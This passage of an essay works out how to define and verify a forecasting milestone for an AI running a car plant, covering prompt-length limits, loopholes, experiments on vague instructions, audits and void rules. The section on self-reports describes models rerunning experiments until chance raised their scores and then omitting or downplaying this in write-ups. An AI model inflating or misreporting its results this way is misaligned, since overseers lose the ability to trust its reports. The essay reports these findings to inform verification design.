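Words are the easiest unit to count, but a company could join two hundred robot settings without spaces and count them as one word. Limiting the number of characters as well prevents this.

Developers of language models usually measure text in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits it. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of about four to five characters per token, depending on the model and the kind of text. A forecaster can't know how the models of 2032 will split text, and a company could choose a model that has a single token for a phrase the company often needs.

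Bits come closest to measuring how much a prompt tells the AI. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Most English text carries far less information than its length suggests, because readers can guess much of it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon asked people to guess a text one letter at a time and told them the right letter whenever they were wrong. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the guesser got 89 right. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter when the reader knows the previous hundred or so letters. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives the bounds of Shannon's estimate as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

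For a 2,000-word prompt, this works out as follows:

- Length: 2,000 words × 6 characters, including spaces = 12,000 characters
- Information: 12,000 characters × 1 bit = 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes
- Range from Shannon's bounds: 7,200 to 15,600 bits

The prompt is tiny compared with the manuals and code a plant already contains. If the plant's machines come with 200 different manuals of 300 pages each, and a page holds 2,000 characters, the manuals contain about 120 million bits by the same rule. A million lines of control code, at 10 bits a line after compression, would add another 10 million. The prompt would be less than a ten-thousandth of the total. On a line with 200 robot stations, even a prompt that covered nothing else would have room for only ten words per station.

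One bit per character is a rough guide. A prompt full of part numbers would contain more, since each random digit carries about 3.3 bits. But Scheibner and colleagues found that for ordinary web text, the number of bits per character keeps falling slowly as a language model is given more of the text, out to about 10,000 characters. The last page of a long prompt would therefore usually contain fewer bits than the first.

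| Unit | A 2,000-word prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 2,000 | A long string of settings can count as one word |
| Characters | About 12,000 | Compressed text can hold far more than ordinary prose |
| Tokens | About 2,400 to 3,000 | The count depends on the model |
| Compressed bits | About 12,000 | The count depends on the compressor, and nobody can check it by eye |

A company could get around a limit in characters by compressing a long procedure and pasting it into the prompt as random-looking symbols. If there are 64 possible symbols, each can carry 6 bits, so 12,000 characters could hold 72,000 bits. With perfect compression, that is enough for 12,000 words of English. A limit in bits would prevent this, because the symbols are unpredictable and each would count as 6 bits.

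The milestone should probably limit the instructions in both words and characters and require ordinary prose. A resolver would then need to calculate bits only if someone disputed whether the text was ordinary.

### General knowledge and knowledge of this factory

A short prompt works only if the reader already knows a lot. Shannon illustrated this with a person guessing a passage letter by letter. If we replace every letter guessed correctly with a dash, most of the passage becomes dashes. An imaginary identical twin of the guesser could restore all of it by making the same guesses, while someone who didn't know English could not. Similarly, "follow the paint supplier's usual curing times" is a complete instruction only for an AI that knows about car paint.

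Information that people prepare for this factory should count toward the limit, such as a list of settings for its robots or the fact that its fourth press jams in damp weather. General knowledge, such as how paint cures, why welds fail and how carmakers schedule their lines, shouldn't count, no matter how many textbooks the model learned it from. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the text would be just as useful in a rival's plant.

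*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar distinction when testing how much AI agents gain from "skills", which are packages of written procedures, sometimes with scripts attached. A skill had to contain expertise for a whole class of problems, not the solution to a particular one. Automated checks rejected skills that included file names, unexplained numbers or expected outputs from the test tasks. A resolver could similarly search an AI's files for this plant's machine names, part numbers and settings.

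Even with these restrictions, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and from 23.9% to 39.6% on tasks about industrial and physical systems. General procedures can therefore help a lot, and a company could exploit this by writing a 5,000-page handbook nominally for "any car plant" but tailored to its own. To prevent this, the exemption could cover only documents that other carmakers could get before the company named its plant.

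Description length gives a more precise version of the distinction. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, explains the standard definitions. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, written H(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The relative complexity H(*s*₁ | *s*₂) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s*₁ when it receives *s*₂ as input. For a factory, *s*₁ could be a complete procedure for running the plant and *s*₂ could be everything the AI knows before anyone prepares it for this plant. Then

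H(procedure | general knowledge)

is the amount of information that is still missing. If this is 10 million bits and people may supply 12,000, the AI has to find out nearly all the rest from the plant itself, through its sensors, its records and its own mistakes.

Algorithmic complexity is a helpful way to think about the limit, but a resolver can't apply it directly because, as Gurevich points out, no program can calculate it or even approximate it to within a fixed error. A workable substitute is to measure the text with a public language model that predates the plant's design. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text counts for.

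Complexity also depends on the programming language. If a short command that prints a particular long random string is added to the language, the string's complexity drops from its full length to almost nothing. The equivalent in a factory is a button marked "run the paint shop". For the same reason, setting the limit as a share of the plant's total description length would be a bad idea. Gurevich gives an example in which changing the language adds a million to both the numerator and denominator of a ratio, which raises it from 1/100 to nearly 1.

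A more serious problem is that description length doesn't measure how much computation a result requires. At 30,000 cars in 90 days, the plant builds about 333 cars a day, and specifying their build order could take up to about 2,300 bits. But if the AI already has the day's orders and the cost of every switch between models, a short program could try every possible sequence and print the cheapest. The program would run for longer than the age of the universe, but its running time doesn't add to the description length. By this measure, someone who gave the AI the best sequence would have told it almost nothing, even though they had done its work for it. Measuring the information with the language model works better here, because the model couldn't predict the sequence and most of the 2,300 bits would count.

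### Loopholes and rules

A company that wants to get around the limit has at least seven options.

| Loophole | How it works | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Links to long documents | The prompt tells the AI to follow the procedure at a certain address | Count every linked document in full unless it is exempt |
| Manuals already in the plant | Engineers write instructions for the AI and file them as a manual | Exempt only manuals that machine makers give to other customers, and documents that human staff used before a set date |
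| Purpose-built tools and interfaces | One command sets off a procedure that engineers wrote | Count the code of any tool that makes the AI's decisions for it |
| Fine-tuning on this plant | People train the model on the right answers for this plant | Ban it before the test |
| Memory from earlier runs | People correct the AI for two years, and it keeps notes | Count everything people told it, or start with an empty memory |
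| Code hidden in the prompt | The prompt contains a program or a block of compressed text | Allow only ordinary prose |
| Messages during the run | The company sends the procedure after the test starts | Limit the length of answers and ban prepared text |

The rule for manuals is harder to apply to a new plant, because there are no documents that human staff have already used there. The company could provide the machine makers' manuals and the building plans, but anything it wrote about operating the whole plant would count toward the limit on instructions.

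Tools are difficult to judge because an AI can't run a plant without them, but they can contain instructions. A command that closes a clamp only does what a worker would do by pulling a lever, while a command called "clear a jammed door" may contain fifty pages of engineers' reasoning. If an AI's tools only let it choose among options that engineers fixed in advance, which Zhang calls "thin" autonomy, the company has probably moved the instructions into the tools. A tool's code should count as instructions if the tool makes a decision that the milestone leaves to the AI, such as which car to build next, but not if it only carries out a decision. Tools that the AI writes for itself during the test needn't count.

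Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. It adds nothing to the prompt, but it can write a whole procedure into the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this in bits. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer that the model expects takes few bits. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice. The excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits she sent minus the number that the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

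EDL = bits sent during training − *n* × bits per new answer afterwards

Say a company trains its model on 10,000 past faults and the right repair for each. If Alice sends 50,000 bits and the finished model still needs 3 bits for each new fault, the EDL is 50,000 − 30,000 = 20,000 bits, which is more than the entire prompt.

But EDL can miss what matters most in a factory. Donoway and colleagues show that what a model learns about rare cases adds little to the total, and rare faults may be the ones that would stop an AI-run plant. A small amount of training can also bring out an ability the model already had, so a low EDL doesn't mean the training was unimportant. Banning any training on this plant's data before the test is simpler. Once the test has begun, the AI can learn from its own records.

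The case for letting the AI keep its memory is better, because human managers also learn on the job. AI agents also seem to be getting better at writing their own procedures, called skills. When Li and colleagues had three agents write skills before attempting the tasks, the agents' pass rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skills. In *Skill∞* (October 2026), Tao, Wu and colleagues let an agent revise its skills after studying its failures. It passed 60.7% of trials on 83 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because the agent in the second could practise and see its scores.

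An AI that worked out by itself how to run the plant should be allowed to use what it learned. But the company should log everything people tell it during practice, and all of that should count toward the limit on instructions. Otherwise, two years of supervised practice could substitute for the forty engineers' manual.

Messages during the run already count as human help, but a limit on hours isn't enough to keep the instructions short. The running example allows people to spend 900 hours advising the AI. At 500 words an hour, they could write 450,000 words, 225 times the length of the prompt. They could also paste in a prepared procedure in seconds. One solution is to limit each answer to, say, 200 words and require people to write it after the AI asks the question. Customer orders and drawings of a new variant needn't count, because they tell the AI what to build and a staffed plant would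 receive them too.

### What happens when instructions leave things out

If the limit is too tight, the test may measure how well the AI guesses what the owner wants. Several recent experiments suggest that this is a real problem.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote six vaguer versions of each, leaving the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) either ambiguous or missing. They tested every combination of five models and four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

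| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as many tasks as with complete instructions, but they broke a rule every time. This is partly due to the study's design, since the agents had to obey rules that nobody had told them and had tools that made breaking them easy. But the owner of a car plant could easily leave out a rule by accident. An AI could build all 30,000 cars and still anger the owner by running the presses at night, because nobody had told it about an agreement with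 the neighbours.

Asking questions would help less with missing constraints than with missing goals. Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered, but estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked had received complete instructions. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent usually notices that it doesn't know what to produce, but it has no particular reason to suspect that there is a rule nobody mentioned.

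In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from long tasks and let agents ask a simulated user for them. The table shows the share of tasks in one of their three sets that each model completed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Complete instructions | One detail missing | One missing, questions allowed | Two missing | Two missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
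| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

These drops probably overstate the effect of removing a detail at random. Pu and colleagues chose half of the altered tasks in this set because agents always failed them without the missing information. They also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could be worse than deleting it. Agents often made a confident but wrong guess about the vague phrase, whereas a missing detail might have led them to ask.

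Guesses like these can do damage in a factory. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,208 instructions for maintaining computer systems, which varied in how clearly they specified the action and its target. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Vague references like "the old one" were the main reason they picked the wrong target. The agents were almost as willing to act when the instructions involved shared systems, where a mistake would spread and couldn't be undone. An AI told to "scrap the old brake parts" might make the same kind of mistake with a press or a furnace.

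Office work shows a similar pattern. *GDPval* (2025), a test based on tasks from 44 occupations, includes an experiment with prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

All of these experiments involved work on a computer, and the tasks in *AM-Bench* had a time limit of five minutes. An AI that runs a plant for three months would have much more time to look around and ask questions, but it would also face many more situations that its instructions didn't cover.

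### How long the prompt should be

An AI given only the prompt "build 30,000 good cars in three months" would have to guess many of the owner's preferences. If the seats arrive late, some owners would want to stop the line, and others to build the cars without seats and fit them later. A human manager might not know which to do either without being told. If the AI failed because it guessed wrong, forecasters would learn little about its ability to run a factory.

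The briefing for a newly hired plant manager is a reasonable model. It assumes that the manager knows how car plants work, and explains what this owner wants and what is unusual about this site. A briefing for the running example might look like this:

| Subject | Words |
|---|---|
| What to build, how much and by when | 200 |
| Quality standards, and when to hold back a car | 300 |
| Spending limits, contracts and whom to call | 300 |
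| Safety rules, legal limits and local agreements | 600 |
| Which goals come first when they conflict | 300 |
| Where to find records, and known oddities of the site | 300 |
| Total | 2,000 |

A limit of 200 words would leave too little room for the constraints, which Huang and colleagues advise users to state first, along with the goals. With 20,000 words, the company could write 100 words about each of 200 robot stations, enough to explain how to handle the most common faults. A limit of about 2,000 words avoids both problems, although 1,500 or 3,000 would be almost as easy to defend.

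Human managers also get help that isn't in the briefing, such as conversations with their predecessors. The AI may have nobody like that to talk to, but it can read all the plant's manuals on the first day.

To decide what to include, the company could borrow a score from Pu and colleagues. They rate each detail at 0, 0.5 or 1 for how likely the task is to fail without it, and again for how easily an agent could guess it. The priority of a detail is

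criticality × (1 − guessability)

A local ban on running the presses at night scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so it belongs in the prompt. Welding the doors before painting them is just as critical, but any competent AI would know to do it, so that instruction scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

Before the run, the company could also test the prompt by giving it to five experienced plant managers who have never seen the site and asking them what the owner would want in each of twenty awkward situations. The prompt is suitable if the managers agree on what the owner wants but don't know how to achieve it in this plant. If they disagree about what the owner wants, the company should rewrite the prompt before giving it to an AI.

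## Proving the result and deciding who judges it

In the running example, a resolver has to establish that a plant built 30,000 good cars in three months, that people worked no more than 9,000 hours, and that the AI received no more than about 2,000 words of instructions. The cars are easy to find, but the hours and words are much harder to check because almost all the records belong to a company that wants the answer to be yes.

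### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt registered before the test | Which text the company submitted | Whether the AI received other instructions |
| Software versions | Whether anyone changed the AI or the plant's programs | Who made a change, if engineers used the AI's account |
| Access logs from gates and computers | Who came in or logged on, and for how long | What they did, or whether they shared a badge |
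| Network logs | When data left the plant and where it went | Whether a person or a program used it |
| Payroll and contractor invoices | Which labour the company paid for | Help from another firm that sent no bill |
| Video | What happened in front of the cameras | What happened anywhere else |
| Vehicle registrations | That the cars exist and have owners | How the plant built them |
| Inspection records, warranty claims and recalls | Which faults people found | Faults that nobody looked for or that appear years later |

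The company can register the prompt without revealing it by publishing its hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from the text. Changing even one comma changes the hash, so anyone can confirm later that the company hasn't altered the prompt.

These records are most useful when the resolver compares them. If the payroll lists 18 people but the gate logs show 60 arriving every day, somebody has to explain the other 42. Remote operators never pass the gate, but they need live video. At 5 megabits per second each, 40 operators would receive about 2 terabytes a day, which would be easy to see in a network log. An AI in a distant data centre might need just as much video, so the resolver has to find out who or what receives it, which may mean visiting a second building.

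Surprise visits can catch large-scale cheating. Three months contain about 270 eight-hour shifts. If a company brings in hidden workers on 27 of them and an inspector visits 30 shifts at random, the inspector has about a 97% chance of catching them at least once. If the company cheats on only three shifts, the chance falls to about 30%. It might need only three shifts to get through a difficult changeover, so the inspector should be present for the whole changeover.

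An independent workshop could also take apart a random sample of cars. If none of 300 cars had a particular fault, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1% on its rate. That bound is useful for badly fitted trim but far too weak for loose steering joints, so the resolver has to rely on the plant's inspection records and customer reports for critical failures.

### Why the company's and the AI's reports aren't enough

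An AI that runs a factory will probably write most of the production log, and recent models have not reported their own work reliably. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's gains after an adjustment for its slowness, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

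The models' write-ups made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results, but Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye don't know how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but people had to check every result regardless. In a factory, an AI might similarly record a technician's twenty-minute intervention as a short stop that cleared on its own. The AI should therefore have no way to edit the gate logs, the car count or the record of interventions.

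Companies can mislead without writing anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an August 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though so far by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A carmaker could similarly announce that human help was "under 1%" when its own estimate was 0.98% and it wasn't sure how to count the contractors. The carmaker should have to give its estimate and explain how it calculated it.

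An earlier Anthropic report concluded that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the judgement about the models' abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the models had become too capable for most of the company's tests. The employees knew the models well, but an outsider couldn't repeat the survey. The same would be true if a carmaker surveyed its own engineers about whether the AI was really in charge of the factory.

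Teleoperation can also look like autonomy in robot videos. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a person's hand at the edge of the picture, making the same movements as the robot's. Musk added that Optimus couldn't yet do this autonomously. Slightly tighter framing would have hidden the hand and left no clue in the video. A resolver should treat company videos as advertising unless the cameras run continuously and the resolver chooses where they go.

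### Who should judge

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, using public sources only | Anybody can repeat the check | Hours and instructions aren't public |
| One named resolver | Quick and consistent | The person may be biased, fall ill or lose interest |
| Expert panel | Covers manufacturing, AI and accounting | Can only judge what the company lets it see |
| Resident auditors | See the work as it happens | Depend on the company's cooperation |

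The resolver would have to guess about the factory milestone's most important limits if they had only public sources, though such sources would be enough for a question about car registrations or a company's announcements.

Some question writers use a panel called a "resolution council" and let the question resolve to the council's best estimate. This lets them ask about things that nobody measures exactly, such as the share of working hours that people spend supervising AI. But forecasters then have to predict the opinions of council members who may not have been chosen yet. The factory milestone needs less judgement because its panel mostly applies written limits to records. The panel's members shouldn't have bet on the question or own shares in the carmaker, and each should have a deputy, since the question may stay open for ten years.

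Resident auditors could collect those records. The closest recent example comes from the AI industry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

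METR published its first big assessment under this kind of access in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help its competitors.

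A company's formal right to redact may matter less than what the auditors see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had relied only on the company's internal report, so they had far fewer secrets to disclose than auditors in a car plant would. Those auditors would see robot programs, suppliers' prices and perhaps unreleased models, so they should expect redactions.

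Access to private data can still change a judge's verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But after seeing extensive private data, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A month before Anthropic's announcement, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic, and that the company can take back any authority it grants. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, a company can dismiss auditors it has invited. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. Gyges thinks that under the rules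 for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw.

A milestone can deal with some of these problems in the agreement that the carmaker signs before the test:

- The company may hide robot programs and prices, but not the number of cars, the hours of each kind of help, the interventions or the length of the instructions.
- The panel, not the company, decides whether a redaction is allowed.
- If the company withdraws access, the test fails.

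The auditors would also have to put in more hours than METR did. METR's eleven weeks come to about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week, while keeping one auditor in the plant around the clock for 90 days takes 2,160. The auditors' hours shouldn't count towards the human help budget as long as they only watch, but telling the AI that a robot is leaking oil would be an intervention.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that access isn't enough without relevant expertise and consistent methods, according to EconoTimes. For a car plant, this means the same auditors should count the hours at the AI-run plant and the comparison plant. Otherwise the comparison might depend on how different auditors decide when a technician is "on standby".

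### The Carmack–Atwood bet

A drafter might try to avoid all this counting by using an existing standard. The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood did this when they bet $10,000 on self-driving cars, payable to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if "completely autonomous" cars meeting SAE Level 5 are commercially available for passenger use in major cities by January 1st, 2030, and Atwood wins if they are not.

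Although Level 5 already sounds precise, the two men added definitions. The car must perform all driving tasks in all conditions except natural disasters or emergencies, and the passenger only chooses a destination. "Major cities" means "any of the top 10 most populous cities" in the United States.

But SAE only defines the levels and doesn't test cars or issue certificates. A car's level describes what its maker designed it to do, not how well it does it. A company could claim Level 5 for a bad car, and Waymo could cover almost every street in a city and still call its service Level 4. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver in Los Angeles and Phoenix, both among the ten largest cities. Someone who thinks the bet is about whether the public can ride in a car with no driver would say that Carmack has already won. He hasn't won under the bet's exact wording, because those cars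 don't drive under all conditions.

Several other cases are unclear. "Any of the top 10" might mean that one city is enough, or that the cars must be available in all ten. The bet rules out human attention during the journey, but that might not cover a remote agent who answers the car's question about a blocked road. A snowstorm that stops human drivers might count as an emergency. The published terms also don't name a judge or say when the bet would be void. That is probably fine for a friendly bet between people who respect each other and have already agreed to negotiate an inflation adjustment in 2030, but strangers with money at stake would need more complete terms.

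A factory milestone could make the same mistake by requiring "Level 4 autonomy" on Ren and colleagues' scale, since nobody certifies those levels either. A better milestone would list what the level is supposed to imply and have the resolver check each item.

### The Tesla questions

Question writers on the prediction market Manifold tried to settle a similar matter without relying on a level. Their question, *When will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving?*, had eleven options, from "before September 2025" to "before July 2026". For a launch to count, Tesla had to give the feature a name that implied no need for human intervention, and the cars had to run on public roads with no person present who was required to oversee them. The feature also had to be "broadly accessible", through a taxi service, new cars or a software update. Continuous remote supervision would disqualify the service,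 but remote monitoring limited to emergencies would not.

These criteria are more careful than most, but every option resolved void on August 31st, 2025, ten months before the last deadline. The creator explained that the question was ambiguous and that they weren't willing to do the work of clarifying it, though they offered to pay for anyone else to set up a better one.

One trader asked whether a service restricted to part of a country would qualify, and another asked what "broadly accessible" meant. A third said Tesla would probably not announce when it began to reduce remote monitoring, because the mix of remote staff and AI would be critical to profits and therefore secret. This trader suggested that the criterion refer to something passengers could see. Criteria based only on what visitors see wouldn't work for a factory, because a control room full of operators may be out of sight.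 Unless the company accepts an audit, the criteria will depend on a fact that no outsider can check.

Part of the dispute was about what "unsupervised" meant. In the comments on Manifold's *Will Tesla achieve unsupervised FSD in 2025?*, one trader thought everybody agreed that the word meant SAE Level 4, and another replied that only Level 5 was full self-driving.

A different creator kept a similar question usable by clarifying it repeatedly. Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) attracted 245 traders. When Tesla launched its service that June, the driver's seats were empty but employees sat in the passenger seats, which the creator hadn't anticipated. The creator decided that an employee who must watch the road with a finger on an emergency brake is supervising the car even if they never use the brake, since the car might have hit a child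 if one had run into the road. The creator would accept a button that only signals the car to stop when it is safe.

The same distinction applies in a factory. Every plant has emergency stop buttons, so having them doesn't show that the AI needs human help. But if someone has to watch the robots and be ready to press a button, the AI depends on that person, and their whole shift counts as human help.

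The creator also decided not to take Tesla's word for it, and to wait for evidence about what had been true in August. In November 2025 Musk said that autonomy was solved or would be within a few months, which looked like an admission that it hadn't been solved in the summer. If Tesla still hadn't been open about remote operation and interventions by June 22nd, 2026, the default answer would be no.

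This approach saved the question but caused problems. In November 2025, two months after the deadline, the creator tentatively proposed a new condition, that miles without anyone in the driver's seat should grow roughly exponentially. Such growth is a reasonable sign of a real service, but people had already traded without knowing about the condition. The question was still open in a later snapshot of Manifold, months after the deadline, and traders gave it a 9% chance of yes.

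Polymarket, where people bet real money, had ruled out the likely partial successes in advance. Its terms excluded programmes restricted to employees or invited testers, as well as cars that delivered themselves from the factory (Fortune, 2025). Tesla's limited launch didn't qualify, and neither did a car that drove itself to its buyer a few days later. A drafter can do the same by listing the five easiest ways to claim success and deciding whether each counts before anyone has a reason to argue.

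### How often questions and answers go wrong

Question writers now also use AI to draft and resolve questions. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 14,073 questions about events in late 2025. Other agents rejected any that seemed ambiguous or hard to resolve, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro then resolved each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties.

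An expert carefully checked 100 of the questions. Three should have been void, which suggests a true rate of about 4%, with a plausible range from 1% to 8%. Metaculus has historically voided about 8% of its questions. The automatic resolver made four mistakes in 100. It reversed one yes and one no, and it gave a definite answer to two questions that should have been void.

These error rates are low, but a factory question would probably be harder. The agents kept only about a tenth of their drafts, and the questions ran for three months at most and mainly concerned things that appear in the news or official data. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, whereas an audit of 9,000 hours of human help would take months.

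All three questions that should have been void lacked a data source. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, and the other two relied on sources that didn't publish the required figure. Gemini 3 Pro would have voided none of the 1,499 questions, because it tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed them. It also had trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a search that found no report of one would be strong evidence that it hadn't happened. A search that finds no report of five new names on a sanctions list proves very little, and the same is probably true of a search for hidden help in a factory.

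Errors matter most when the event is unlikely. Suppose a milestone has a 2% chance of happening and the resolver gives the wrong answer 5% of the time in either direction. The question then resolves yes with probability

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068

A forecaster who wants a good score should say about 7%, and fewer than a third of the yes answers would be correct. For a strict version of the factory milestone, it is therefore more important to require strong proof before a yes than to avoid an occasional unfair no.

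AI could still help the panel by comparing payroll with gate logs or searching video for people. In Metaculus (2023), 60 forecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would resolve yes-or-no questions on the platform by 2030. But if the same model runs the plant and checks the records, it may overlook its own mistakes, so the panel should at least use a different model to check them.

### If nobody runs the test

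A resolver can't find evidence of a test that never took place. AI might be able to run a car plant for years before any carmaker found it worthwhile, much as the first AI systems to reach adequacy in research may go unnoticed. The drafter can word the question in three ways:

| Question | If nobody runs a test | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Has a plant passed by the deadline? | No | 17.5% |
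| If a company starts a test, will it pass? | Void | 54% |
| Could a plant pass if a company had to try? | Somebody has to guess | 47.5% |

The probabilities reuse the invented figures from the Bayes' rule example. There is a 50% chance of general AI. With it, an attempt happens 40% of the time and succeeds 75% of the time. Without it, an attempt happens 25% of the time and succeeds 20% of the time. The chance of an attempt is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 32.5%, and the chance of a pass is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 17.5%. The chance that an attempt passes is 17.5 ÷ 32.5, or about 54%.

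The last two rows differ because an attempt is evidence of general AI. Companies are more likely to try when they have capable AI, so learning of an attempt raises the probability of general AI from 50% to about 62%. If a law forced a carmaker to try, that probability would stay at 50%, and the chance of success would be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 47.5%. The true gap is probably larger, since companies will also tend to try in their easiest plants.

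The "could" wording is closest to what people usually want to know about AI, but it has no factual answer until someone tries. A panel could give its opinion, but forecasters would then be predicting that opinion. The "if a company starts a test" wording can be checked, but in this example the question has a 67.5% chance of being void, which would waste the forecasts. Companies could also rehearse privately and register a test only when they were sure of passing. The panel should at least keep a public list of registered tests and count any that a company abandons as a failure.

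"Has it happened?" is the best main question because it always gets an answer. The drafter can add two smaller questions, on whether any company will start a registered test by the deadline and whether the first such test will pass. If only one company ever tries, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the main event. Someone who gives 30% for an attempt and 50% for its success would then get 15%. If they give 25% for the main question, they have either made a mistake or expect later attempts to do much better than the first.

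### Void rules, late evidence and disputes

The rule for missing records should depend on who caused the gap. If missing records always voided the question, a company whose test was going badly would have a reason to lose them. If the company deletes a log, switches off cameras or sends the auditors home, the answer is no. If a fire at the auditors' office destroys the only copy, it is fair to void the question, though keeping a second copy elsewhere would make that very rare. If an earthquake stops the plant, the question stays open for a new test, and the answer is no if there is no time left for one.

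Late evidence is easier to handle if the criteria have one deadline for the event and another for the proof. In the running example, the cars need six months to find buyers, so the resolver couldn't give an answer on the day of the deadline anyway. A timetable might look like this:

| Time after the deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The three-month test must have ended |
| 6 months | The period for selling the cars ends |
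| 9 months | The panel publishes a provisional answer and its evidence |
| 10 months | The period for disputes ends |
| 12 months | The panel gives its final answer |

Until the tenth month, anyone can submit evidence about what happened during the test, even if it was discovered afterwards. They should have to identify a limit the panel applied wrongly or a fact it got wrong. Complaints that the AI wasn't "really" intelligent don't qualify. The panel may clarify its reasoning during this period but may not add conditions.

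If a former employee reveals a hidden control room two years later, the panel should publish a correction but leave the bets settled, so that winners can safely spend their money. People betting large sums could add a separate agreement about fraud.

If a company claims success but lets no one check it, the question should resolve no when the period for proof ends. Sometimes the company will in fact have succeeded, so forecasters should lower their estimates of a yes to allow for this. If a plant has a 17.5% chance of passing but one successful company in ten would refuse to open its records, the question has only about a 16% chance of resolving yes.

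## A complete milestone, tested on ten cases

A resolver needs the limits on output, labour, instructions and proof in a single text. The wording below is an original example that no forecasting platform has adopted. The headline question is "By December 31, 2035, will an AI system have run a car plant for at least 90 days with no more than 1% of the usual human labour?"

### The full wording

1. Deadline: The test ends by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2035.
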